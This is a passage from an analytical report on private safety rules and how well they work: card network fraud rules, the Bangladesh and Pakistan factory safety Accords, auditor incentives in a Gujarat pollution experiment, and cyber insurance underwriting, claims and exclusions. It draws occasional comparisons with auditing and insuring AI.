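Other laws did contribute. American rules limit a consumer's loss on a lost or stolen debit card to $50 if the consumer reports it within two business days. If banks could leave the losses with cardholders, the networks would have less reason to police shops. Laws that require companies to disclose breaches make leaks harder to hide. Hayashi adds that governments often drove the move to chips in other countries. The American shift is therefore the better test of private rules, and it came later and achieved less than the European one. In 2023, in-person fraud of all kinds amounted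 to 14.2 cents per $100 on the big American debit networks and 0.7 cents on cards in the European Economic Area, according to the Kansas City Fed.

Courts also decide how far the contracts can be enforced. After hackers broke into the systems of the shoe retailer Genesco in 2009 and 2010, Visa charged Genesco's two banks more than $13m, and the banks collected it from Genesco. In 2013 Genesco sued Visa directly. It argued that the charges were an unenforceable penalty, and that Visa had not shown that the thieves stole all the card data used to calculate them. The case settled, leaving open whether such charges are lawful.

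Merchants have done better by arguing over the wording of their own contracts, which determines how much of the loss a flow-down clause passes on. In *Schnuck Markets v. First Data* (2017), an American appeals court held that a $500,000 limit on liability applied to a supermarket chain's share of such charges. First Data, the payment processor, had to absorb the rest.

### Where the networks' power ends

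Few merchants can do without Visa and Mastercard, and switching between them does not avoid the security standard, because both enforce it. A shop can avoid most of the controls by outsourcing its card processing to a specialist, but the specialist then has to meet them. Outsourcing probably improves security at the average shop but makes a failure at a processor like Heartland much worse.

The networks also had an unusually manageable problem. Banks record card fraud every day, so they can see quickly whether a measure works. The networks aim only to keep card data secret and make copies useless, and engineers largely agree on how to do this. Cyber insurers, who also set security conditions, deal with rarer and more varied losses. Buyers who write safety terms into AI contracts have a less settled list of precautions to copy.

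That power weakens where shops can rely on a domestic card network, such as UnionPay in China. ATM Marketplace reported that Visa left out domestic transactions in China when it announced dates for shifting liability at cash machines. UnionPay does take part in the shared technology. The Congressional Research Service lists it among the members of EMVCo, the body behind the chip specification, and U.S. Payments Forum's *EMV Fraud Liability Shift* (2017) includes it among the networks that applied the American shift. A Chinese shop may therefore read the same kind of chip as an American one, but if it takes only domestic cards, Visa has nothing to withhold from it.

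Russia built a domestic payment system after Western sanctions in 2014. When Visa and Mastercard suspended operations there in March 2022, cards that Russian banks had already issued kept working inside the country. The two networks had cut off every Russian merchant, regardless of how well it protected card data, so they could no longer make merchants protect that data by threatening to cut them off.

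## Factory audits and the Bangladesh Accord

Clothing brands deal directly with their suppliers, so they can enforce a safety rule more simply than Visa can. A German retailer has no right to inspect a factory in Karachi, but it can stop ordering from one that refuses an inspection. Many retailers have used this power to make suppliers get a certificate from a private auditor since much of the industry moved to Asia in the 1990s. Disasters at Ali Enterprises in Pakistan in 2012 and Rana Plaza in Bangladesh in 2013 showed how weak those audits could be. After Rana Plaza, brands and unions signed a binding contract, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which stopped factories from choosing their own inspectors.

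### Certified three weeks before the fire

The Italian company RINA, which had also certified the tanker Erika, certified the Ali Enterprises factory in Karachi on August 20, 2012, according to Social Accountability International's *Q & A*. The certificate was for SA8000, a private standard for working conditions that includes health and safety. On September 11 a fire at the factory killed more than 250 people.

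The European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR), which works with the victims' families, reports in *RINA certifies safety before factory fire in Pakistan* that RINA had left the audit to a local subcontractor. According to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Fire kills 286*, the SA8000 audits failed to reveal that the factory was operating illegally, lacked fire exits and had bars on all its windows. Social Accountability International, which owns the standard, later reported that the factory had kept the auditors out of parts of the building and that they had not noticed false documents.

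RINA (2018) replied that the factory had complied when the auditors visited but had stopped complying by the time of the fire, two months later. The card networks defended their assessments of breached firms in much the same way. A corridor could become blocked or an alarm could break in two months, but it is hard to believe that the factory barred its windows and lost its fire exits in that time.

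The eight-storey Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed on April 24, 2013, killing at least 1,134 people. Cracks had appeared in the walls the day before, but workers who raised the alarm were told that the building was safe. The European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR) filed a complaint about the German firm TÜV Rheinland's audit of a factory in the building. The audit's scope may have been as much of a problem as its quality, since an auditor who checks pay records and fire extinguishers is not usually qualified to judge whether a building's columns can carry its load.

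ECCHR argues that the market rewards superficial audits. Factories or brands usually hire the auditors, often announce visits in advance, and rarely arrange interviews with workers away from the factory. Brands also press suppliers for low prices, which gives factories a reason to seek lenient auditors instead of paying for repairs. Richard Locke, a political scientist then at MIT, said in Pakistan Today's *Inspectors certified factory as safe before disaster* that after a decade or more, private monitoring alone had not produced lasting improvements in most factories, however well trained the auditors were. Swagath (2026), in *Pakistan wage audits failing to protect garment workers, report says*, describes similar failures in audits of pay.

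Auditors faced little legal risk. Victims' families sued KiK, the German discounter that was the factory's main customer. A court in Dortmund accepted jurisdiction in 2016 but later dismissed the claim because it was filed too late. RINA refused to sign a mediation agreement that would have led to payments to the families, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit*. French courts, by contrast, had convicted RINA over the Erika spill.

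### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether auditors favour the firms that pay them comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to submit an annual audit to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly $800. Some auditors were evidently skipping some of the required measurements.

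The experiment included all 473 plants that had to submit this type of audit in two industrial regions. Duflo and colleagues randomly placed about half of them under new rules for two years. They assigned an auditor to each of these plants at random and paid the auditor a flat fee from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges then visited a random 20% of the sites unannounced and measured the same pollutants again. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' earned more. To see how honestly auditors reported under the ordinary rules, the engineers also re-checked a sample of the other plants without warning the auditors.

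| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 240 | 233 |
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | Random assignment |
| Average fee and who paid | $480, the plant | $900, a central pool |
| Re-checks the auditor knew about | None | 20% of readings |
| Readings that falsely showed compliance | 29% | About 5% |

Ordinary auditors seem to have invented many of their figures. They reported that 7% of airborne particle readings exceeded the legal limit, but 59% did when engineers re-checked. The auditors also reported 73% of readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, while the engineers found only 19% there. A reading in that range would let a plant pass without looking suspiciously low.

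The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditing firms that worked under both the old and new rules at the same time reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the other plants. Their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary), mostly because their waste water was cleaner. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the gap, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings nearly halves it. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, a change that could be due to chance.

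The regulator's penalties help explain that pattern. The regulator issued closure warnings or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where a plant was only slightly over. The dirtiest plants were therefore the most likely to be punished if auditors reported honestly, and they made nearly all the reductions. A private scheme that copied the audit reform would still need somebody able and willing to punish firms that failed their audits.

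Duflo and colleagues cannot say which part of the reform mattered most, because they introduced the parts together. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began receiving a bonus for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise it separately. They also warn that over a longer period auditors might collude with the people re-checking their work. Still, the reform cost only about $1,300 per plant, against a tentative estimate of $7,300 in benefits.

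*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 factory audits for global brands and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid instead of the buyer. They also reported fewer when a member of the team had audited the factory before, and when the team was less experienced, less trained or all male. Nobody assigned these auditors at random, so some of the differences may come from the factories. A buyer may pay for an audit because it already suspects a problem. But the result on payment agrees with the experiment. AI developers that have pledged to hire outside auditors face the same question of who should choose and pay them.

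### What the Accord requires

Three weeks after Rana Plaza collapsed, the global union federations IndustriALL and UNI signed the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) with about 40 clothing companies. The programme is run by a committee with equal numbers of company and union representatives and the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, as chair. The committee appoints a chief safety inspector, who may not also work for a brand, union or factory. It cannot interfere with inspections or reports without clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence.

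The brands pay for inspections in proportion to how much they buy from Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year each. As in the reformed Gujarat audits, the factory neither chooses nor pays the inspector. The contract does not provide for random re-checks of the inspectors' work, but anyone can read their reports. The inspector has two weeks to write each report and at most six more to publish it with any repair plan. A union or another customer can then see that a factory has locked exits, which they rarely can when a brand commissions its own audit.

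Signatory brands must require factories to make the repairs by a deadline. If a factory has to close for the work, the brands must also require it to keep its workers employed and paid for up to six months. When a factory refuses to cooperate, each signatory that buys from it must issue warnings and eventually stop ordering. If six signatories each buy a tenth of a factory's output, together they can threaten 60% of its sales, whereas one acting alone could threaten only 10%, and the factory might find another customer to replace it.

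The Accord also deals with the cost of repairs, which ordinary audits left to the factory. Brands must negotiate prices and other terms that make the repairs affordable for their main suppliers, or else offer loans, invest jointly or pay for the work directly. They promised to maintain their orders from these suppliers for at least two years, provided the business remained commercially viable. A factory owner is more likely to borrow for new fire doors if the customers who demanded them are expected to keep buying.

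A brand could buy up to about 35% of its volume from factories that received only occasional or small orders. These factories needed only a limited first inspection unless it revealed high risks.

Walmart, Gap and other North American retailers set up a separate scheme in 2013, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. It also inspected factories and required members to stop buying from those that refused repairs. But unions were not parties to the agreement, so they could not take a retailer to arbitration for breaking its promises. This made the Alliance's enforcement weaker than the Accord's, though its engineers may have been just as good at finding hazards. The Alliance closed at the end of 2018.

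### How much the factories have repaired

The Accord grew quickly, reaching 220 signatory brands by July 2015, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. The International Accord (2026), which now oversees the programme, reports that the Accord's successors had 248 brands by September 30, 2026, covering 1,766 factories with 2.8 million workers.

Inspectors found hazards like those at Ali Enterprises, and factories fixed many of them. By late 2017, 94.8% of factories had removed lockable gates, according to FashionUnited's *Bangladesh Accord update*. Factories had completed 80% of repairs overall, though only 120 of more than 1,600 had finished everything their initial inspections required.

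Nearly nine years later the overall rate was almost the same. By June 30, 2026, the Ready-Made Garments (RMG) Sustainability Council, which now carries out the inspections, had verified repairs for 81% of 156,325 findings, leaving nearly 30,000 without a verified repair. Factories said they had fixed 88%, so some of the remaining repairs were waiting for an engineer to check them (RMG Sustainability Council, 2026).

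The flat rate understates the progress, because new inspections keep finding hazards and factories join and leave. The council also revised its method for the 2026 reports, according to RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026). The share of factories that have finished their initial repairs is more informative. In RMG Sustainability Council's *Monthly Report August 2025* (2025), 649 of 1,891 factories (34%) had a letter recognising this, compared with roughly 7% in 2017.

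But 81% of the hazards found in the initial inspections have also been verified as fixed, so new hazards do not explain the whole backlog. The Accord's organisers acknowledge that hundreds of factories have not finished their repairs. Either brands are still buying from factories that miss their deadlines, or the programme keeps extending the deadlines. Ending an order is a severe penalty for a missing sprinkler, and workers may lose their jobs as a result.

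The repair figures are much better evidence than a certificate, because engineers return to check individual hazards. They do not show how many lives the Accord saved, because factories were not randomly assigned to it and disasters on the scale of Rana Plaza are too rare for a simple comparison of deaths before and after.

### Two brands go to arbitration

Most private safety schemes punish suppliers, but the Accord also lets unions bring claims against brands. The steering committee has 21 days to decide a dispute, and either side can then appeal to binding arbitration. The winner can ask a court in the brand's home country to enforce the award. The New York Convention, an arbitration treaty, requires courts in most countries to recognise foreign awards, with limited exceptions.

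IndustriALL and UNI brought claims against two global brands in 2016. IndustriALL's *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration* says the first case to settle was about whether the brands had made suppliers meet repair deadlines and had negotiated terms that let suppliers afford the repairs. In September 2017, the arbitrators decided they could hear both cases but the brands' names should stay secret, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Tribunal Issues Termination Orders Following Settlement by the Parties* (2018). They planned a hearing for March 2018.

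Both brands settled before the hearing, one in December 2017 and the other in January 2018. The second agreed to pay $2m towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a fund for the unions' work on pay and conditions, as IndustriALL's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand* reports. The repair money averages at most about $13,000 per factory, which might pay for some fire doors but not for rebuilding a weak structure. The arbitrators closed both cases in July 2018, after the brands had done what they promised.

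The threat of a ruling evidently put pressure on the brands, since they paid to avoid one. But the arbitrators never decided what the contract's least precise promise, to make repairs affordable, required, and no court had to enforce an award. The cases also took about two years. IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* adds that the unions' lawyers worked for free. A supplier or a small charity might not have been able to pursue such a claim. Secrecy also spared the brands much of the embarrassment that might deter others.

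### Factories the brands do not reach

Bangladesh's main association of garment manufacturers represents about 4,000 factories, and the industry employs more than four million people, according to AFP's *Bangladesh garment workers win 36% wage rise after weeks of protests* (2026). By these figures, the Accord covers fewer than half the factories but probably around two-thirds of the workers, because its factories are larger than average. A workshop that sells only to local shops or to foreign brands that have not signed can ignore the Accord without losing customers.

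In October 2025, a fire at a garment factory and a chemical warehouse in Mirpur, a district of Dhaka, killed at least 16 people trapped behind locked exits. According to the International Accord's *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire* (2026), no signatory listed either site as a supplier, as far as the organisers knew. The Accord's inspectors had no access to the buildings, though a government inspector could in principle have entered both.

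The Accord also needed Bangladesh's permission to operate. Factory owners challenged it in the country's courts, and in 2018 the High Court ordered it to stop work there. The government wanted national bodies to take over. In 2019 the Accord reached a deal with the manufacturers' association that let it continue for a 281-day transition period, according to Just Style. The RMG Sustainability Council took over the inspections in June 2020.

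Factory owners sit on the council's board with brands and unions, though they had no seats on the original steering committee. Including them may make repairs easier to arrange, but it also gives the inspected firms a say over the inspectors. A recent change to the complaints system suggests how much the brands and unions now depend on the board. In November 2025 the brands and unions announced that workers would be able to complain about pay and other matters as well as safety. By February 2026 the expansion was on hold and was to follow a slower schedule that the board had approved.

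Contracts signed in Europe could therefore set the safety rules for Bangladeshi factories, but they could not guarantee that anyone would be allowed to check compliance. A foreign AI auditor who needs access to a developer's offices or computers could face the same problem if the developer's government objects.

### Pakistan, and the brands that leave

The brands and unions agreed in December 2022 to set up a similar programme in Pakistan, ten years after the Ali Enterprises fire. By September 30, 2026, it covered 457 factories with 524,668 workers, according to TexTalks' *Hugo Boss to rejoin Pakistan accord in January 2027* (2026). Engineers had carried out 456 initial inspections. Repairs are at an earlier stage than in Bangladesh, and the organisers are still working out who can pay for them. The International Accord's *Pakistan Accord Supplier Briefing 10* says the organisers had completed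 more than 80 cost schedules to help factories and their customers plan the work.

The International Accord announced in September 2026 that the two programmes together had 300 signatory brands. These brands have headquarters in 26 countries and buy about $26bn of goods a year from Pakistan and Bangladesh. A Spanish and a Japanese brand that sign up for the same country accept the same inspections, which is a step towards harmonisation. But extending the model to a second country took nearly a decade, and a brand that signs the framework does not have to join both programmes.

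IndustriALL's *Brands and trade unions renew Pakistan Accord* (2026) reported that more than 100 brands signed the Pakistan agreement again when it came up for renewal in January 2026, but that four declined, including Germany's Hugo Boss and Poland's LPP. Hugo Boss said it would rely on its own audits. FashionUnited's *Hugo Boss and LPP urged to rejoin Pakistan Accord* (2026) describes the public inspection reports that campaigners cited on the two companies' suppliers. Lockable gates and stored goods obstructed the escape routes at one Hugo Boss supplier, and lockable gates could have trapped workers at an LPP supplier.

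Protesters gathered outside a Hugo Boss shop in London in April, and in October the company said it would rejoin the Accord on January 1, 2027. Public reports helped campaigners put pressure on the company when it was no longer bound by a contract. But Hugo Boss sells under a name shoppers know, and a wholesaler of unbranded shirts would have less reason to worry about a protest.

Law may also be doing more to encourage brands to join the Accord than it did in 2013. IndustriALL's *Thirteen years on* (2026) credits the Accord with helping to inspire laws that require large companies to look for abuses in their supply chains, including a European Union directive adopted in 2024. Such laws give brands another reason to join, so the recent growth in signatories is weaker evidence than the first 220 signatures that market forces alone can persuade brands to sign.

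The Pakistan agreement will renew automatically until the end of 2029. The current Bangladesh agreement expires on December 31, 2026, and in April the brands and unions were still preparing to negotiate its replacement.

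## Cyber insurance

A cyber policy covers a business's costs from hacking and computer failure, such as lost income, lawsuits over stolen data and sometimes a ransom. Cyber insurers do much of their own checking and, like the shipowners' clubs, may have to pay for what they overlook. They therefore avoid the conflict of interest that weakened the factory audits. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the American think tank CSIS, says the industry treats cyber as its main model for insuring AI.

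### A gap between two kinds of insurer

In the mid-1990s Steven Haase, the broker for Security First Network Bank, an online-only American bank, could not find cover for it against hackers. According to Carrier Management (2022), bank insurers considered hacking a technology risk, while technology insurers thought a bank's risks belonged with bank specialists. Haase set up an agency to sell a new kind of policy. *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods and Wolff, 2024) dates the first internet security policy to 1997.

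Insurers then began removing digital losses from their general policies. In 2001 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, specified that electronic data is not tangible property (ALFA International). Under that wording, a general liability policy that covered damage to a customer's property no longer covered wiping the customer's files. The American Academy of Actuaries (2024) says the separate cyber market generally grew in response to such exclusions, although the first cyber policy came before the 2001 change.

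Early cyber insurers had almost no data. Ty Sagalow of AIG recalled estimating the cost of an attack by comparing it to a fire, and called the assumed frequency "a complete guess". But AIG reportedly sold $100m of cover with a loss ratio of 11%, meaning claims used only 11 cents of each dollar of premium.

These insurers also checked their clients carefully. AIG gave a 25% discount to customers whose security an outside body had audited and certified. Haase's agency tested clients' networks and advised on how to rebuild them. One insurer estimated in 2000 that the best companies spent up to 30 cents of each premium dollar helping clients avoid losses.

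Audits became less common as the market grew. California passed a law in 2002 requiring companies to tell people when their data had leaked, and by 2007 more than half the American states had similar laws. Customers who learned of a leak could sue, so companies wanted insurance. New insurers entered this profitable market, and most replaced audits with questionnaires. Woods and Wolff describe a "race-to-the-bottom" in which firms bought from the insurer with the shortest questionnaire and the fewest required controls. In 2018 the median loss ratio for American cyber policies was still 35%, compared with 62% for property and casualty insurance generally, so insurers had little reason to change.

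### How an underwriter judges a client

Suppose a Canadian food wholesaler with $80m in yearly revenue applies for $5m of cover. The underwriter first sends a questionnaire asking whether the company encrypts its data, how quickly it installs security updates, and whether staff use multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from an app. The wholesaler's IT manager ticks "yes" for MFA, forgetting an old warehouse account that still needs only a password.

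Many insurers also scan the company's systems from outside. The scanner needs little more than the company's email domain to find its public-facing servers, and it can detect software that the maker no longer supports or a remote-access service open to the whole internet. It cannot detect the warehouse account or show whether anyone has tested the backups. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024) describes the resulting choice for researchers as one between good data on part of a network and poor data on all of it. Some insurers have tried to get the missing data by collecting security settings directly from cloud providers, with the client's agreement.

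The underwriter may then refuse to issue the policy until the wholesaler closes the open service. The premium usually depends much more on revenue and industry than on security. If the premium is $50,000 and good security earns a 10% discount, the wholesaler saves $5,000, which won't pay for a $40,000 security project. The wholesaler may still do the project if the insurer requires it for cover and customers insist that the wholesaler be insured.

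### The ransomware losses

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files, and the attackers demand money to unlock them. From 2018 it became the largest source of cyber claims. It also hit small firms that had no valuable card data to steal but could not operate without their computers. Woods and Wolff collected the loss ratios that American insurers reported to the state regulators' association, including these five large ones:

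| Insurer | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chubb | 29% | 28% | 61% | 77% | 54% |
| AXA | 57% | 66% | 98% | 87% | 66% |
| AIG | 36% | 55% | 101% | 131% | 48% |
| Travelers | 23% | 32% | 86% | 73% | 35% |
| Beazley | 8% | 22% | 48% | 39% | 20% |

Insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums and began to make cover conditional on multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection and response, software that watches each computer for signs of an attack. Firms in many industries thus faced similar requirements within a short time, without a general law. FIR Risk Advisory's *When Insurance Becomes a Security Tool*, a summary of a 2025 Berkeley paper on healthcare, reports that 80% of respondents had added controls, staff or audits to qualify for cover or reduce their premiums. These motives are self-reported, but it is plausible that a hospital would buy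 security software to keep its insurance.

Insurers based the conditions more on experience and guesswork than on statistics. One insurer told researchers it had overhauled its ransomware model, but the new one came "from my understanding and not from real data".

Prices have since fallen. Trout reports that premiums and loss ratios returned to their pre-pandemic levels, and cites a 2025 report in which the broker Aon described the market as still favouring buyers. Insurers dropped their conditions during the last long period of cheap cover, but they do not seem to have done so this time, at least on paper. In January 2026 Trout wrote that insurers had reached a consensus on requiring MFA and endpoint detection. Schwarcz and Wolff were more sceptical, writing a few months earlier that insurers "sometimes" require such controls.

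Neither description shows how often insurers turn away clients that fail to meet the conditions. An insurer can keep a question on its form and stop checking the answer, which is roughly what happened in the 2010s. The same commercial pressure remains, since Schwarcz and Wolff report that clients and brokers push insurers to keep assessments light.

### The sceptics' case

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security held a meeting on how to expand the cyber insurance market. Officials hoped that insurers would learn from claims which precautions worked, reward firms that adopted them, and update their list of precautions every year, faster than any regulator could. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, argue that the market grew but insurers did not do this.

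They argue that insurers had little data on anything except leaks of personal information, because companies did not have to report most attacks and attackers changed their methods before the data could accumulate. Insurers relied on questionnaires, which cannot reveal whether a firm has set up its encryption badly, so they based most premiums on revenue and industry. A firm that spent more on security could therefore expect to pay about the same as before. An insurer that tried to check more thoroughly would have had to pay for experts while its competitors did not.

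Some evidence supports pricing by size. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* describes one study of web-hosting companies in which network size explained 71% of the variation in abuse, and dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. A study by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re also found that revenue was the best predictor of claims. An insurer can therefore stay profitable while ignoring most of what its clients do about security.

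According to CSIS's summary of Schwarcz and Wolff's view, insurers routinely reimbursed ransoms and so arguably helped to finance the gangs attacking their customers. Paying can be an insurer's cheapest way to get a client working again, while most of the harm from encouraging the gang falls on its next victims. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that insurance can create moral hazard among criminals as well as policyholders.

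### Why insurers often do not learn what went wrong

Insurers that have paid for thousands of attacks may still not know which precautions failed. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) found that lawyers often keep that information from them. The four researchers conducted 69 interviews, including 28 with lawyers, 20 with technical investigators and 16 with people in insurance. They presented their early findings at a public online workshop and withdrew one after investigators there contradicted it. The study was independent of insurers, though Schwarcz and Wolff were among its authors.

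A policyholder that discovers an attack typically calls a hotline, which a law firm often runs for the insurer. The firm then hires the technical investigators. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand the other's documents, and a report that the victim ignored a security update would help the people suing it. If the investigators work for a lawyer, the victim can argue that their findings are confidential legal advice.

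Courts have not always accepted that argument, so many lawyers now prefer to have no report. One lawyer said that the share of cases with a written report fell from about 75% to at most 25% after a court ruling on a breach at the bank Capital One. Another lawyer argued at length with an investigator over whether a report could say "the server was vulnerable". One of the largest American cyber insurers saw a forensic report in fewer than 5% of its claims.

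Most insurers accepted this because smaller lawsuits lead to smaller claims. A minority of underwriters objected that it stopped them from learning which controls worked. The researchers did not measure whether firms became less secure as a result, and some lawyers said they passed on recommendations just as well by phone. But insurers don't hear those calls, so they can't compare the recommendations across firms. Trout, who defends regulation by insurance, concedes the problem and thinks only changes in public policy can fix it.

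This practice also depends on national law. Woods told The Stack that some lawyers were trying to bring the American approach to Britain, but that it was much less common there because fewer people sue over breaches. An insurer that applies the same security conditions in both countries may therefore learn more from a British failure than an American one.

### Which controls reduce claims

Marsh, a broker that sells cyber insurance, produced the most useful comparison of individual controls by matching clients' questionnaire answers with their later claims. In the table, a higher ratio means a larger difference in claims between firms with and without the control.

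| Control | Marsh's ratio |
|---|---|
| Hardening (for example, switching off services the firm does not need) | 5.58 |
| Managing administrator and other powerful accounts | 2.92 |
| Monitoring individual computers | 2.23 |
| Installing urgent updates within seven days | about 2 |
| Training staff | 1.76 |
| Filtering email | 1.56 |
| Multi-factor authentication | 1.44 |

MFA, the control insurers are best known for demanding, came last. Yet Microsoft found that it cut the risk of an attacker taking over an individual account by 99%. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* suggests that MFA may lose much of its effect when a large organisation introduces it unevenly or faces determined attackers. Claims investigations support the first explanation. Team Cymru's *What Cyber Insurance Claims Reveal About Real Cyber Risk* reports that Woods, who also does research for the insurer Coalition,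 traced around 40–60% of incidents to stolen passwords and unenforced MFA. The food wholesaler described above would have counted as having MFA in Marsh's data.

Marsh compared one control at a time and did not adjust for other differences between firms, so the ratios also exaggerate a control's effect if careful firms adopt many controls at once. Another industry study found that 69% of ransomware victims with MFA paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. MFA cannot restore encrypted files, so the firms that had it were probably better prepared in other ways.

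Academic evidence supports the same conclusion but has similar weaknesses. A survey of Israeli firms found that 80% of those without six basic controls had suffered an attack in the previous year, compared with 42% of those with them. The controls included multi-factor authentication, strong passwords and up-to-date software. The firms reported their own controls and attacks, and a firm with poor monitoring may not know it was attacked.

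*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* reviewed 18 such studies, 11 of them from industry. Hardening and prompt updating were consistently the most effective controls, a finding less likely to reflect vendors' interests because neither is easy to sell as a product. The review concludes that how well a firm implements a control matters more than whether it has one, so mandating particular controls is unlikely to reduce risk on its own. This limits the usefulness of insurers' checklists, which mostly record whether a firm has each control.

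### Has scanning changed the picture?

Trout argues that the sceptics are describing an older market. Insurers now scan clients' systems continuously instead of relying only on a yearly form, so they can warn clients about a dangerous flaw during the policy term. One technology-based insurer said that ransomware claims fell by 65% between April and September 2020 after it sent such warnings. That is the company's own figure, and without a comparison group we can't tell how much of the fall the warnings caused.

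Trout also attributes the losses of 2020 and 2021 largely to the pandemic, which sent employees home to work on poorly protected computers. This cannot be the full explanation, because loss ratios had already risen in 2019 for four of the five insurers in the table above. The improvement in 2022 is also hard to interpret, because higher prices, better security and the war in Ukraine, which may have disrupted ransomware gangs, all came at about the same time.

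*Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that over eight years the best quarter of American cyber insurers had loss ratios averaging 29% below the market's. It argues that accurate pricing alone cannot explain this, and credits careful selection of clients, required controls and advice. However, some insurers in any market will do better than average, and an insurer can lower its ratio by charging more or turning away risky clients without making anyone safer. Beazley's results look like more than luck, since its ratio was below those of Chubb, AXA and AIG in each of five years. Beazley offers security services along with its policies, but these figures can't separate the effect of those services from that of its choice of clients.

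Vendors of security software have tried a stricter approach. Since 2014 more than 20 have offered warranties that pay customers if the product fails to stop certain attacks. Woods and Wolff found that these warranties impose much more detailed security requirements than cyber policies did, and the vendor can often see whether the customer complies. But their conditions and limits leave customers with much less protection than the advertised sums suggest. The backup company Rubrik, for example, offered its $5m warranty only to customers who stored five petabytes of data with it. Warranties have remained a minor product compared with insurance.

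### Merck and the war exclusion

In June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world. The American and British governments later blamed the Russian military. Trout puts the total cost at roughly $10bn and the insured losses at $3bn.

The American drug company Merck claimed about $1.4bn under its property policies, which covered every risk they did not exclude. Its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for hostile or warlike action by a government. In December 2021 a New Jersey court ruled for Merck. It reasoned that such exclusions had traditionally applied to armed conflict, and that the insurers could have changed the wording to exclude cyberattacks. An appeals court agreed in May 2023, and the parties settled in January 2024 before the state's highest court could decide.

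Merck's property insurers had therefore been providing silent cover. This weakens Trout's argument that insurers had priced catastrophic attacks well, which he bases on the American cyber market's loss ratio of only 32.4% in the year of NotPetya. Merck's claim was nearly half the size of all insured losses from the attack, but it fell on property insurers, so it would not have appeared in the cyber market's results.

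### An instruction from Lloyd's

Lloyd's of London is a market where separately funded groups called syndicates sell insurance and reinsurance to clients around the world. The corporation that runs the market can restrict what a syndicate sells, so its instructions have more force than a trade association's advice.

In July 2019 Lloyd's told syndicates to state in every policy whether it covered cyber losses. The rule applied first to property policies, from January 2020, and later to liability insurance and reinsurance. In August 2022 Lloyd's told syndicates to exclude certain state-backed attacks from stand-alone cyber policies starting or renewing from March 31, 2023. The exclusion had to apply to attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities, and syndicates had to explain in each policy how the parties would decide which state was responsible.

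Suppose a Chilean mining company wants $100m of cyber cover. No single insurer will provide that much, so its broker builds a "tower" in which a Lloyd's syndicate pays the first $10m of a loss and other insurers cover successive layers above that. The insurers higher up usually adopt the first policy's wording, because conflicting terms can lead to disputes. The Lloyd's exclusion can therefore end up in the contracts of insurers in Santiago or Zurich that Lloyd's does not supervise.

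Reinsurers can also pass exclusions on to insurers, as they did with the shipowners' clubs. By January 2021, reinsurers were receiving 46% of cyber premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff report that many cyber insurers now exclude state-sponsored attacks.

Even the wording varies. Lloyd's let syndicates choose whether to cover computers outside the country under attack, as long as the policy was clear about it. If another attack on Ukraine spread to an American drug company, one syndicate might pay and another might not. The change was also not entirely private, because the Bank of England's insurance supervisors had been pressing insurers about silent cyber cover since 2017.

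Like the cancellation notices in the Persian Gulf, the instructions harmonised who pays for losses. They did not require the mining company to install anything, and they gave insurers less reason to ask how a client would survive another attack like NotPetya.

### Standards that attackers can study

Hackers look for whatever a security standard has missed, unlike corrosion, which does not adapt to a ship surveyor's methods. After firms adopted multi-factor authentication, attackers found ways around its weaker forms, such as taking over the phone number that receives the code. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* notes that none of the controls it reviewed would stop a criminal from impersonating a chief executive with AI-generated video, because that attack does not require breaking into the company's network.

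AI is also reducing the time firms have to react. CSIS cites a Gallagher Re estimate that the time between a software flaw's disclosure and its first use in an attack fell from more than two years in 2018 to about ten hours in 2026. InsuranceNewsNet reported that only 24% of the firms in Marsh's study installed urgent updates within seven days. Seven days was a demanding target when Marsh collected its data, and the card networks' security standard still allows 30 days, but both are now far too slow for a flaw that attackers exploit on the first day.

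Attacks are also getting cheaper. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig described a ransomware operation in which a person chose the target and an AI agent did the rest. Gangs used to leave many small firms alone because attacking them was not worth a skilled team's time. Insurers base their prices on records of who gets attacked, and most of those records come from that period.

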